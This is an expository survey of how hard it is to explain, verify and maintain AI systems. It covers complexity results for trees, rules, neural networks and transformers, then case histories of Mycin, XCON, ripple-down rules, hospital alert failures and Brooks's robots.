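Multilayer networks have the hardest entry in every row, or tie for it, so the common opinion holds up fairly well. But the simpler models have one bad entry each. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees like ID3's. The path that a case takes through a tree is always a sufficient reason, but it can include facts that make no difference. If a tree for the door checked for a theft report before a badge, the path for a visitor with neither would be "no theft report, no badge", although the missing badge alone settles the decision. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* that a computer can easily find a reason from which no fact can be dropped. It is hard to make sure that no shorter reason exists using different facts.

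The threshold unit's bad entry, for counting completions, is also less serious than it looks. The problem resembles counting the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can count the completions quickly if the weights are small whole numbers, and can quickly get a close estimate otherwise. Neither is true of multilayer networks, under standard assumptions. Using a finer scale of difficulty and some limits on the weights, they also prove that the smallest change is harder to find in networks of 36 layers than in networks of six.

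### Readable rules and the cost of leaving things unsaid

Multilayer networks are hard to explain and check because they can reproduce any logic circuit without being much larger than the circuit. For example, a unit can compute the "and" of five inputs, each 0 or 1, by adding them, subtracting four and outputting the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network can therefore encode any logical puzzle that a circuit can.

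A set of readable rules can contain such puzzles too. Audemard and colleagues compared seven kinds of classifier on nine questions. Three are requests for explanations, and six are checks on behaviour, such as whether a rise in an applicant's income could ever turn a loan approval into a refusal. All nine are easy for decision trees. None of them is easy for sets of if-then rules, ordered lists of rules, two kinds of voting ensembles of trees, or two kinds of neural network. So the sharpest division on this measure is between decision trees and rules, although both are explicit statements, and rules fall on the same side as neural networks. The results are the same whether people wrote the rules or a program learned them.

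This problem is worse for richer knowledge bases. Levesque and Brachman (1985) argue in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that the more a language can express, the harder it is to work out what follows from its statements. Their simplest case is a university database that lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. A program can find the number of courses by counting the rows. Now suppose that csc148 or csc149 or both are also computer science courses, but that csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number. There are now three courses, but the program can't find this by counting rows. It has to infer that csc149 is not a computer science course, because its number is odd, and therefore that csc148 is.

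A standard database has no way to record an "or" of this kind. First-order logic does, and it also has "not", "all" and "some". Levesque and Brachman observe that its power determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". However, no program can decide in every case whether one first-order statement follows from others. Even without "all" and "some", the question is coNP-complete. An engineer could make the inference engine stop after a time limit, but would then find it very hard to specify which conclusions the engine will reach. This limits how well anyone can predict or verify a knowledge base, even one in which every line is clear. The people who maintained large rule bases often reached their own limits much sooner than these computational ones.

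Designers can avoid the problem by restricting the language, although a system that acquires its knowledge piecemeal may need the full range. They also have to choose the restrictions carefully. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, warn that the computation needed for inference is "perilously sensitive to small changes" in the language. In the small language they studied for describing types of people and things, the time needed to decide whether one description covers everything that fits another grows with the square of the descriptions' length. But adding one operator, which narrows a relation such as "friend" to "male friend", makes the task as hard as deciding whether one logical formula implies another.

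Neural networks designed to be interpretable show a similar jump. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results, so a user can see what each input contributes. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that letting inputs interact in groups of some small fixed size makes the smallest sufficient reason as hard to find as in a general network. The original design, without interactions, does not have this problem.

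### Verifying a whole network

To verify a network, an engineer specifies the inputs it may receive and the outputs it must never give, then checks whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. Sälzer and Lange proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that this problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. It is also NP-complete for deep networks only four units wide, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026).

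Checking is difficult when a network's units output zero until their total becomes positive, so that each unit is either off or on. For any fixed pattern of off and on units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check, but there can be a great many patterns. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an upper limit that grows as n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n units in each hidden layer. With five inputs and three layers, doubling the width multiplies this limit by 1,024.

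Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, can be far harder to check. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) analysed a simplified transformer that accepts or rejects a text and whose attention steps each retrieve information from exactly one position. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. Mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists for problems this hard, whereas this is only believed for NP-complete problems.

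The proof uses the fact that a small transformer can count extremely high. A transformer whose size grows only moderately with a number N can count to 2^(2^N), which is about 4.3 billion when N is 5 and has 309 digits when N is 10. An engineer could build a transformer whose shortest accepted text is too long for any amount of testing to find.

Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that every transformer of this kind has an exact equivalent in a standard logic for sequences, although the formula can be exponentially larger. For these networks, this partly settles the dispute between Smolensky and his critics over whether a symbolic description can be exact, since an exact one exists but may be too long to use. They attribute the difficulty of verifying these transformers to their compactness, because a program that checks a very compact description has to expand what the description leaves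 implicit. The course database is a similar case, in which one short "or" stood for several possible lists of courses.

### Finding a circuit inside a network

Researchers can look for a circuit, a small set of units responsible for some behaviour, instead of treating the network as a whole. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this is in multilayer networks. Deciding whether some set of at most u units can reproduce the network's output without the others is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂-complete for all possible inputs. The problem remains hard if the network has few layers or the circuit is small, and computers cannot reliably find even approximately smallest circuits.

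Some more modest questions are easy to answer. A computer can test units one at a time to find every unit that responds strongly to one set of examples and weakly to another. It can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit known to be essential. One way is to remove units until the behaviour breaks and then put the last one back. The circuit may still include many units that contribute nothing.

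Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular program for finding circuits, which removes one component at a time, is in effect solving this easier problem, since it runs quickly and so is unlikely to be solving the hard one. They suggest this explains why some published circuits match the network on the test examples but fail elsewhere. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the mathematics and did not test it experimentally.

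### Worst cases and working systems

All these results concern the worst case. If a question is NP-complete for some kind of system, no known method is fast on every system of that kind, but the question may still be easy to answer for many of them. Levesque and Brachman make the same point about programs that prove theorems, which may work well on a wide range of questions but will always fail on some short ones. How much the hard cases matter depends on the use. A mathematician can wait months for an answer, but a robot needs to know quickly whether it is raining and where its umbrella is.

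Engineers can translate any NP-complete question into satisfiability, the question about the building's door rules, and programs for satisfiability often work well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues recommend this approach for circuits that have to work on a single input, but they do not think it is possible for circuits that have to work on all inputs, because Σ₂-complete questions are too hard to translate this way.

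Trained networks might also be easier to check than the artificial ones in the proofs. For some problems, the hard cases are so contrived that a little random noise removes the difficulty. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that this is not true of exact network verification. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks could have some helpful structure, but think the experiments so far suggest that they don't.

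Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on the seven verification programs that completed the 2025 round of this annual competition. A typical task is to prove that no change within a set limit to one image of a handwritten digit would alter a network's answer. The leading program calculates bounds on the network's possible outputs and splits the problem into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose. Each task has a time limit, and a wrong verdict loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns. Exact verification is therefore feasible for some trained networks, but a proof of this kind covers only changes to one image within the set limit. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

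*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews results on explanations that tell people what would have had to be different for a decision to change. It finds that such explanations are hard to compute in many cases, and proves that under certain assumptions they are also hard to approximate. A law that entitled every rejected applicant to be told the smallest change that would have reversed the decision could therefore require an answer that, for some models, no program can reliably provide in time.

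The classifications also don't account for the human reader, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. The classifications measure a computer's working time relative to the size of the model, so even an enormous decision tree counts as easy to explain. Suppose a system has to report whether an odd number of 30 switches are on. A network can do this with 30 hidden units, but a tree has to test every switch on every path, so it has more than a billion endpoints. An engineer who converted the network into the tree would make all nine of Audemard's questions formally easy, but the tree would be as long as a list of every combination of switch settings.

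## Case histories of rule-based systems in years of use

Complexity theory shows how hard it can be to explain or check a set of rules, but not how hard it usually was in practice. Some rule-based systems ran for years in laboratories, hospitals and factories, and their maintainers left fairly detailed records. The maintainers usually had little trouble following a single chain of reasoning, but found it much harder to tell how a change would affect thousands of other rules.

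### How Mycin answered "why" and "how"

Mycin, the medical program of the 1970s, worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could supply the identity, then for rules that could supply whatever those rules needed. When no rule could help, it asked the doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example from a consultation in which Mycin has reached its fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital:

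```
identity of the organism
└─ Rule 003 needs its category
   └─ Rule 037 needs to know if the infection came from the hospital
      └─ no rule supplies this, so Mycin asks the doctor
```

Instead of answering Mycin's question, the doctor could type WHY. Mycin then displayed Rule 037 in English, separating the conditions it had already established from the one still open. It had established that the organism was rod-shaped, gram-negative (the result of a standard stain) and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection did not come from the hospital, the rule would give evidence of strength 0.8, where 1 is certainty, that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain, to Rule 003, which uses the organism's category to find its identity.

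The doctor could use HOW to move down the chain of reasoning. When the doctor asked how Mycin knew that the organism was facultative, it cited Rule 027. When the doctor asked how it knew the result of the stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question.

Mycin could explain its reasoning because, for each goal, it recorded the rules it had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. It could therefore also explain why it had not reached some conclusion. Producing the explanations in English took little extra work, since programmers had built every rule from a library of 60 components and written one English template for each. The facility grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp, and the research group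 realised that doctors could use the same display if it were in English.

This kind of explanation is perfectly faithful in one respect, because it displays the rule that the program ran. It does not require a second, simpler model of the program, which might not match it.

Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, extended it into a program called Teiresias, which let a medical expert repair Mycin's rules. If the expert thought Mycin had named the wrong organism, Teiresias displayed the rules behind that conclusion. The expert could ask HOW about any doubtful condition until they reached a rule they disagreed with or found that a rule was missing. They then typed the correction in simple English, and Teiresias translated it into Mycin's rule language and displayed the translation for approval. Teiresias also compared the new rule with a summary of existing rules that had similar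 conclusions. If most of those mentioned where the organism had entered the body and the new one did not, Teiresias suggested adding that condition. It then ran the case again.

This is close to an ideal example of manageability, since someone who couldn't program could find a mistake, correct it and see the result in one sitting. Rerunning the case confirmed that it now came out right, but the expert still didn't know how the new rule would affect other patients.

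### What Mycin's rules left out

William Clancey found a different gap when he tried to teach medical students with Mycin's rules, using a tutoring program called Guidon. He had expected to reuse the explanation facility largely unchanged. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes how little it could do for a student.

One of Mycin's rules forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug collects in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule base contains nothing about bones or teeth. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for instance if the infection could kill the child and the drug would not, but Mycin had no way to work that out. When Clancey asked doctors for the missing reasons, they very often couldn't explain why a rule they believed and followed was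 correct, or gave their reasons slowly and tentatively.

The order of conditions within Mycin's rules also encoded a strategy that no rule stated explicitly. Rule 535 has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is some evidence for two particular bacteria. Their order makes no logical difference, but Mycin checked them in sequence and asked the doctor for any information it lacked. Placing age before alcoholism therefore kept it from asking whether a small child drank, and placing meningitis before bacterial meningitis made it work from general diagnoses to specific ones. An engineer who reordered the conditions could have made the consultation worse without changing what the rule concluded.

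The order of Mycin's rules usually meant nothing. The program tried them in the order people had entered them, so if a student asked why it considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer was that the alcoholism rule had a lower number. Nothing in the rule base showed whether an order was deliberate or accidental.

Mycin could display the rule that needed the answer to a question, but not the reasons the rule was right or the question was sensible at that moment. Leaving out these reasons also made the rules harder to correct. Clancey rebuilt the rule base as Neomycin, with the strategy stated separately, and needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their conditions were for. Some terms had also changed meaning as the rule base grew. A culture's "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and freedom from contamination. Mycin still performed correctly,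 but anyone who wanted to change a rule containing the word first had to find out which meaning its author had intended.

In 1983 Clancey thought that a more principled design would prevent such drift. By the time of *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he saw it as an inherent part of changing any representation. The paper also describes how the Mycin team stopped seeing rules as modules that people could change independently, and began to see the knowledge base as something to design and maintain as a whole.

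Making everything explicit also has a drawback, according to the later article. Neomycin had a general instruction to ask broad questions before narrow ones. A designer could replace it with the conditions that justify it, such as that the doctor is in a hurry and the narrow finding is rare. Someone would then have to record how rare every finding is, and the program would have to find out whether the doctor was in a hurry. The program would also stop asking broad questions first whenever the stated conditions didn't hold, even if doing so might have helped. A vague rule that is hard to explain can therefore be more robust than the precise rules that would replace it.

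### XCON and the growth of a rule base

Unlike Mycin, which never went into routine clinical use, R1 had to keep up with a changing business. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it to complete and check orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. In *The Formative Years*, he says that the first version took about three months of work, had some 250 rules and could handle simple orders by April 1979. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but by September it had about 750 rules, so the true figure was nearer a third. Dealing with special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

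Digital then had six experts examine the program's output for 50 real orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and Digital began using the program in January 1980. The experts checked the program's output rather than its rules, which anyone with the right training could have read.

At this stage McDermott found it straightforward to add knowledge. Each rule specified the situations in which it applied, so a new rule would run only when it was relevant. This was true up to a point, but whether a rule ran also depended on how the inference engine chose between matching rules. At each step, the engine compared all the rules with the current state of the order and ran one that matched. If two rules matched and one had all the other's conditions plus more, the engine ran the more specific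 one.

If one rule puts a module in the next free slot, and an engineer adds another for modules that draw a lot of power, the engine will skip the old rule for those modules, even though its text has not changed. The new rule's actions also change the state of the order, which affects which rules match on the next step. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each.

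Digital renamed the program XCON and kept extending it. After seven years it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. That is around 60 rules a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming increasingly hard to change.

The individual rules were still readable. One that McDermott printed in 1981 has eight conditions and takes perhaps a minute to read. But the rules could now affect each other in many more ways. With 750 rules there are about 281,000 pairs, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million, so eight times as many rules make 68 times as many pairs. Most pairs never interact, because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask. But an engineer who changes a rule has to know which pairs do interact, and can't find that out just by reading the rule.

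The annual turnover is weaker evidence against rules than people sometimes assume. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues built a similar program for telephone equipment at AT&T. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, they cite a yearly change of 40–50% in the product knowledge of Digital's XCON, and report nearly the same rate for some of AT&T's own products. Because the products were changing, any program that configured them would have had to change as well, but the use of rules affected how difficult each change was.

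### What RIME was meant to fix

Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME, and its engineers began to rewrite XCON in it. The name stands for "R1's implicit made explicit", which refers to more or less the same problem that Clancey diagnosed in Mycin. In the original program, a rule might state a fact about a product, choose between two options or move the program on to its next subtask, and nothing marked which of these it did. RIME gave each kind of rule a defined role. Within a subtask, some rules propose what to do next, others eliminate proposals or choose among them, and others carry out the choice. Someone adding a rule then knows where it belongs and which other rules will compete with it.

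Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version while Digital was still writing it. They could judge its potential from how it was organised, but nobody had yet maintained it through years of product changes. One of them, Judith Bachant, worked at Digital and had helped to develop RIME, so the assessment was not independent.

Most of what is known about XCON comes from people with a stake in how it was judged. McDermott built it, and members of Digital's own team wrote the ten-year retrospective *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*. The AT&T engineers were outsiders, but they were presenting a rival approach. Builders have good reasons to describe their program as a success, and to describe an old version as a mess once they have a new one to offer. The systems with a long record are also not typical. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer,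 Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes its system as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation.

### Restricting and checking the knowledge

AT&T's program PROSE stored its product knowledge as descriptions instead of instructions. For example, one shelf of equipment had seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack had to share, so a statement limited the number of packs of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. The statement did not specify when to use it, so PROSE could apply it both to generate a valid order and to check one that a customer had drawn up by hand.

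The language had no way to express "not" and no full "or", which kept inference fast, in line with the trade-off Levesque and Brachman had described. It could also detect many contradictions automatically, some as soon as an engineer entered a statement, much as a compiler rejects a badly formed program. Wright and colleagues report no major problems in describing their products within these limits, and say that product experts could follow the descriptions with a little help. They do not say how PROSE fared over a period as long as XCON's.

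When a theory is written as explicit statements, a program can check it and sometimes find errors that human readers miss. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) describes a tool that tests theories against experimental results. Each theory is a set of statements that a rise in one quantity makes another rise or fall. The tool looks for chains of these statements that lead from what the experimenters did to what they observed, without assuming that any quantity rose and fell at the same time. When researchers applied it to published, peer-reviewed theories about nerves and glands, it found errors that nobody had seen before, using the data that the original papers had offered as support.

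Menzies's review also questions the common assumptions that people will quickly spot a flaw if the knowledge is written at a high enough level, and that they will understand a program if they can watch it run. He gives examples where the first assumption fails, and argues that watching a program run is far from a complete method of maintenance. He also points out that a tool for maintaining a knowledge base itself contains knowledge about what counts as an error and how to repair it, and that somebody has to maintain that knowledge too. About a third of the kinds of maintenance in his classification had no research behind them, and he attributes these gaps to this regress.

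The largest hand-written knowledge base is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense. It has taken well over a thousand person-years and contains more than 20 million statements. A person can still read any one of these, but there are too many to survey as a whole. Cyc's builders divided the statements into contexts and required consistency only within each one, so vampires can exist in one context and not in another. They also found general-purpose inference too slow, so they added many specialised reasoning procedures.

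### Adding exceptions instead of editing rules

From 1984, GARVAN-ES1 produced about 6,000 interpretations of thyroid tests a year at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. It grew to some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. Menzies cites it as a case where there was always one more essential change to make, and notes that a knowledge base may never stop changing even if its subject does.

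Paul Compton and his colleagues noticed that the experts who supplied the corrections justified their judgements differently depending on the context, and never explained how they had reached them (Kang, Preston and Compton, *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*). An expert who says "because the thyroid-stimulating hormone is high" may only mean that this distinguishes the patient from another they have in mind. If an engineer turns the remark into a rule for all patients, the rule will be wrong for some of them.

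Ripple-down rules keep each remark in the context in which the expert made it. An expert who disagrees with a conclusion adds an exception to the rule that produced it and leaves the rule itself unchanged. The program stores the case that prompted the exception.

Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, give an example from the rebuilt Garvan system. A patient has low T3 (a thyroid hormone), a low FTI (an index of another) and high TSH (the hormone that stimulates the thyroid). The program gives diagnosis 11, and the expert thinks it should be 15. The program then displays this patient beside the earlier one for whom someone wrote the rule for diagnosis 11. Their records differ in three ways, one of which is that the new patient is marked as sick. The expert selects that difference, and the program adds it to the tree. With two other branches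 left out, the result is:

```
no thyroid disorder: 00
└─ except if T3 is low and FTI is low: 32
   └─ except if TSH is high: 11
      └─ except if the patient is sick: 15    (new)
```

A sick patient with normal T3 never reaches the new line. The earlier patient was not sick and still gets diagnosis 11. The new line can change the conclusion only for patients whose conclusion would otherwise have come from the rule just above. The expert therefore doesn't need to know about the several hundred other rules, whereas an engineer changing XCON did need to know about its other rules.

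The guarantee limits where a change can have an effect but does not ensure that the effect is right. In the example, the expert compared the new patient with only one earlier patient and picked one of three differences. Every later patient with the same hormone results who is marked as sick will now get diagnosis 15, unless someone adds a further exception. The method also tends to produce repetition. If being sick matters in the same way under five other rules, the expert has to add it five more times, each time after the program gets a case wrong.

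Converting GARVAN-ES1 reduced it to about 550 simpler rules and let people write rules at ten an hour instead of about two a day. At those rates, 550 rules would take 275 days by the old method and 55 hours by the new one. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage somewhat, because by then the builders had years of stored cases and knew the subject much better.

Kang and colleagues extended the method to cases that need several conclusions at once, such as a patient with two unrelated conditions. This weakens the isolation, because many stored cases can now reach the place where the new rule goes. The program shows the expert one of these cases, and the expert picks a feature that distinguishes the new case from it. The program then discards every stored case that this feature rules out and shows another, repeating this until none are left. To cancel a wrong conclusion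 without replacing it, the program adds an exception that has no conclusion.

To test this, they replaced the human expert with a simulated one, a set of rules that a program had learned from the same data, and had it choose the features. The resulting systems made about as many errors on new cases as rules that a computer had learned directly, except when the simulated expert chose features at random. The structure of the tree limits how many cases a bad rule can affect, but accuracy still depends on somebody knowing which differences matter.

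### The record of ripple-down rules in use

PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in daily use, added comments to chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. It went into service with about 200 rules, and a trainee pathologist added some 1,800 more while it was running, without a programmer's help. Each day it supplied comments, which a pathologist checked, for around 100 of the hospital's roughly 500 reports. Its rules had not become harder to manage by the time it went out of use. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, it went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases or receive its comments.

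Some of those involved founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the method to laboratories. Compton, Peters and colleagues (2006) report in *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* that one customer's pathologists added more than 16,000 rules over 29 months, during which the system interpreted six million cases. That is about 18 new rules a day, or one for every 375 cases. Digital did not report a comparable rate for XCON with so little help from programmers.

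The company's logs cover a longer period. *Industrial Applications* describes a knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules in eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten or less in each later year. The median time to add a rule was a minute or two. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) reports from such logs that adding knowledge remained quick regardless of the knowledge base's size or age. This is the clearest evidence that a rule base can grow for years without becoming harder to change, and that XCON's trouble was therefore not inevitable.

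The logs measure how fast people wrote rules, not how often the resulting comments were right. The pathologists may have kept adding rules because medicine and their customers' needs kept changing, or because earlier rules kept going wrong, and the number of additions doesn't show which. Interpreting laboratory results also suits the method, because each case is a fixed list of values and an expert can see at once whether a comment fits, whereas an XCON order took a thousand steps, each dependent on earlier ones.

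The people who report these results also have ties to the product. A footnote in *Industrial Applications* discloses that Compton has a small shareholding in Pacific Knowledge Systems. The same document says that in every known industrial use but one, someone with previous experience of the method had promoted it. If the method is as good as its record suggests, it is surprising that it has so rarely spread without such a promoter.

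In one of those uses, researchers at IBM compared ripple-down rules with two learned systems, a decision tree and a statistical model, for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All three did about equally well on addresses from the region that had supplied the examples. On addresses from across India, the ripple-down rules did much better, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address should look like. The decision tree was also readable, so the rules probably did better because of the human knowledge in them rather than their readability.

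### Hand-written and learned rules on the same thyroid data

Gaines and Compton used the Garvan records for a closer comparison between the hand-built ripple-down rules and rules that programs had learned from the same cases. The programs were ID3, which learns decision trees, and Induct, which learns ripple-down rules. Induct picks the most common diagnosis, finds conditions that select it better than chance would, and repeats the process on the exceptions and the remaining cases. The researchers used 8,000 cases to build the rules and kept 1,514 for testing.

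| | Rules | Errors on the test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple-down rules written by hand | 550 | 2.8% |
| ID3 | 502 | 2.71% |
| Induct | 195 | 2.31% |

The difference between 2.8% and 2.31% is about seven patients, which could easily be chance. Learning the rules therefore lost no accuracy and saved a great deal of work. Induct took 154 seconds to produce 174 rules that accounted for all 9,514 cases. The learned rules had more conditions on average, so the total number of conditions fell proportionally less than the number of rules, from 731 in the hand-built set to 478 in Induct's.

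Gaines and Compton explain that the expert ended up with more rules than Induct because the expert saw one wrong case at a time and made the smallest distinction that would fix it, while Induct had statistics on all the cases at once. But Induct could only use the measurements already in the database. At St Vincent's, pathologists also introduced new concepts as they wrote rules, and no program could have learned these from the existing records.

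The Garvan archive also shows how quickly rules can go out of date, however they are written. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 cases from 1979 to 1990 into eight consecutive blocks and used Induct to learn a set of rules from each. The rules from the first block made errors on 0.52% of their own cases, 4.34% of the next block and 12.27% of the last. The largest disruption came in 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures as work on the expert system began, so installing the system had helped to change the data it had to interpret. Someone reading the rules could not have seen any of this, because each rule still accurately summarised the cases that had produced it.

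### Hospital alerts that stopped working

Modern hospitals rely on large numbers of simple rules in their electronic records. A typical rule displays an alert if a patient takes a certain drug and has not had a certain test within a year. Such rules are about as readable as rules can be, and each works almost independently of the others, so the interactions that troubled XCON's engineers hardly arise.

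Rule-based systems still fail, sometimes for years before anyone notices. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It stopped working because someone changed the drug's internal code in another system, and the rule still checked for the old code. An alert about testing children for lead stopped after somebody accidentally edited the rule. In the other two cases, a software upgrade set off many spurious alerts, and a fault in an outside drug classification led the system to recommend drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking one.

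Only the lead alert failed because of a change to the rule itself. In the amiodarone case, a doctor reading the rule in English would have seen a correct statement about the drug. The error was in the link between the word "amiodarone" and the code, which had been correct when someone wrote it. Brachman and Levesque require the readable statements in a knowledge base to cause the system's behaviour. The amiodarone statement still did, but it no longer meant what its readers thought it meant.

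A missing alert is hard to notice, because a doctor who sees no reminder will normally assume that none is needed. Wright and colleagues also surveyed the officials responsible for clinical computing at other hospitals. Of those who replied, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds experienced malfunctions at least once a year. People who have had malfunctions may be more likely to answer a survey about them, so the true rates could be lower.

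A later study by Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 cases from 14 sites in the United States. The most common causes were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in conceiving it, and new terms or codes. Staff usually learned of a malfunction from a user's complaint, which is a better way to find alerts that appear when they shouldn't than alerts that fail to appear.

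The researchers found some of the malfunctions by plotting how often each alert appeared over time and looking for sudden changes. This method doesn't require anyone to read the rule, so a hospital could also use it to monitor a neural network.

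## Case histories of behaviour-based robots and evolved controllers

Rodney Brooks, whose laboratory at MIT built a series of mobile robots from the mid-1980s, also relied on watching a system instead of reading its program. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) reports that debugging had not been "a great source of frustration or difficulty", because anyone can watch a robot and see at a glance how it interacts with the world. Other builders who tried his method had a harder time, even though their robots' programs were written entirely by hand.

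### Allen, layer by layer

Brooks's first robot, Allen, was about 17 inches across and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes its program, which Brooks called a subsumption architecture. The program consists of small modules that all run at once and send each other messages along fixed connections. Each module has at most 16 possible states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Brooks grouped the modules into layers. He debugged each layer thoroughly before adding the next, and did not alter it afterwards.

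A higher layer can intervene in a lower one by suppressing a module's input, which replaces the incoming message with a different one, or by inhibiting a module's output, which blocks it. The lower layer keeps running in either case.

Allen's bottom layer avoids obstacles. It treats each sonar echo as a push away from the obstacle that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds the pushes together. If the combined push is strong enough, a module called Runaway sends the robot in the direction of that push. Another module, Collide, halts the robot if something is directly in front of it. With only this layer, Allen sat in an open space until something approached, then moved away. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

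In the next layer, a module called Wander picks a random heading about every ten seconds. A second module adds this heading to the push from the obstacles and sends the result to the motors, suppressing Runaway's command. If the heading is due north with a strength of 1, and a wall one metre to the west pushes east with a strength of 1, the robot will go north-east. If the wall is two metres away, its push is a quarter as strong, and the robot will go about 14 degrees east of north. Collide is unchanged and can still halt the robot.

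The third layer explores by looking for a distant place that seems reachable and sending a heading towards it, which suppresses Wander's random heading. The new heading still goes through the module that adds the obstacles' pushes, so Allen may swerve around a person and end up off course. The exploring layer therefore uses the wheels' rotation to track how the robot has actually moved, and sends corrected headings until Allen is close to its goal.

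Allen's bottom layer makes a momentary picture of nearby obstacles from the sonar readings, and its exploring layer has a module, Pathplan, that stores an angle to turn and a distance to travel. But Allen has no lasting map of the room, no list of steps and no central store that all the modules can consult. Its detour around a chair results from a heading, a push and a correction that come from different modules, even though it looks planned.

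Allen could recover from some mistakes. A sonar error could make it choose a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot would then approach until the wall's push roughly cancelled the goal's pull, and stop. After a few seconds without movement, another module would start a search for a new goal, which got Allen away from the wall without any module representing that a wall was in the way.

### The world as its own model

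Brooks justified this design with the slogan that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it "appropriately and often enough". A robot that senses a wall whenever it needs to keeps no record of the wall that could go out of date, as the drug code in the Boston hospital's alert did.

Herbert, a later robot, took the idea further. It was built to wander around offices and take empty drink cans from people's desks. Brooks writes that its behaviour modules did not communicate with each other inside the robot. The module that found cans drove the robot until its arm was in front of one. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would grip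 the can and pull back its arm, although no programmer had planned for that.

The slogan assumes that sensors can supply what the robot needs. But a sonar pulse can glance off a smooth wall and never return, so the robot fails to detect the wall. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, points out that the robot might then do better to remember that there was a wall a moment ago. Bryson, in *Modularity and Specialized Learning*, gives an example where better sensors would not help. A robot patrolling an office has to pass through the same junction more than once on each round and leave in a different direction each time. The junction always looks the same, so the robot needs some record of where it has been or where it should go next.

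### Maes's comparison of the two approaches

Pattie Maes, whose work Brooks's laboratory had drawn on, compared the two traditions point by point. In *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence* (1993), she describes them as extremes, with perfectly good positions in between.

| | Knowledge-based AI | Behaviour-based AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | One advanced skill, such as medical diagnosis | Several simpler skills, such as finding a way around and collecting objects |
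| Link to the world | A user who describes the problem and carries out the solution | Sensors and motors |
| Goals | One problem at a time | Many goals at once, often in conflict |
| Contents | Static statements and a program that interprets them | Active modules without a shared store |
| Development | Programmers supply a complete and correct model | The system learns, or programmers gradually add modules |

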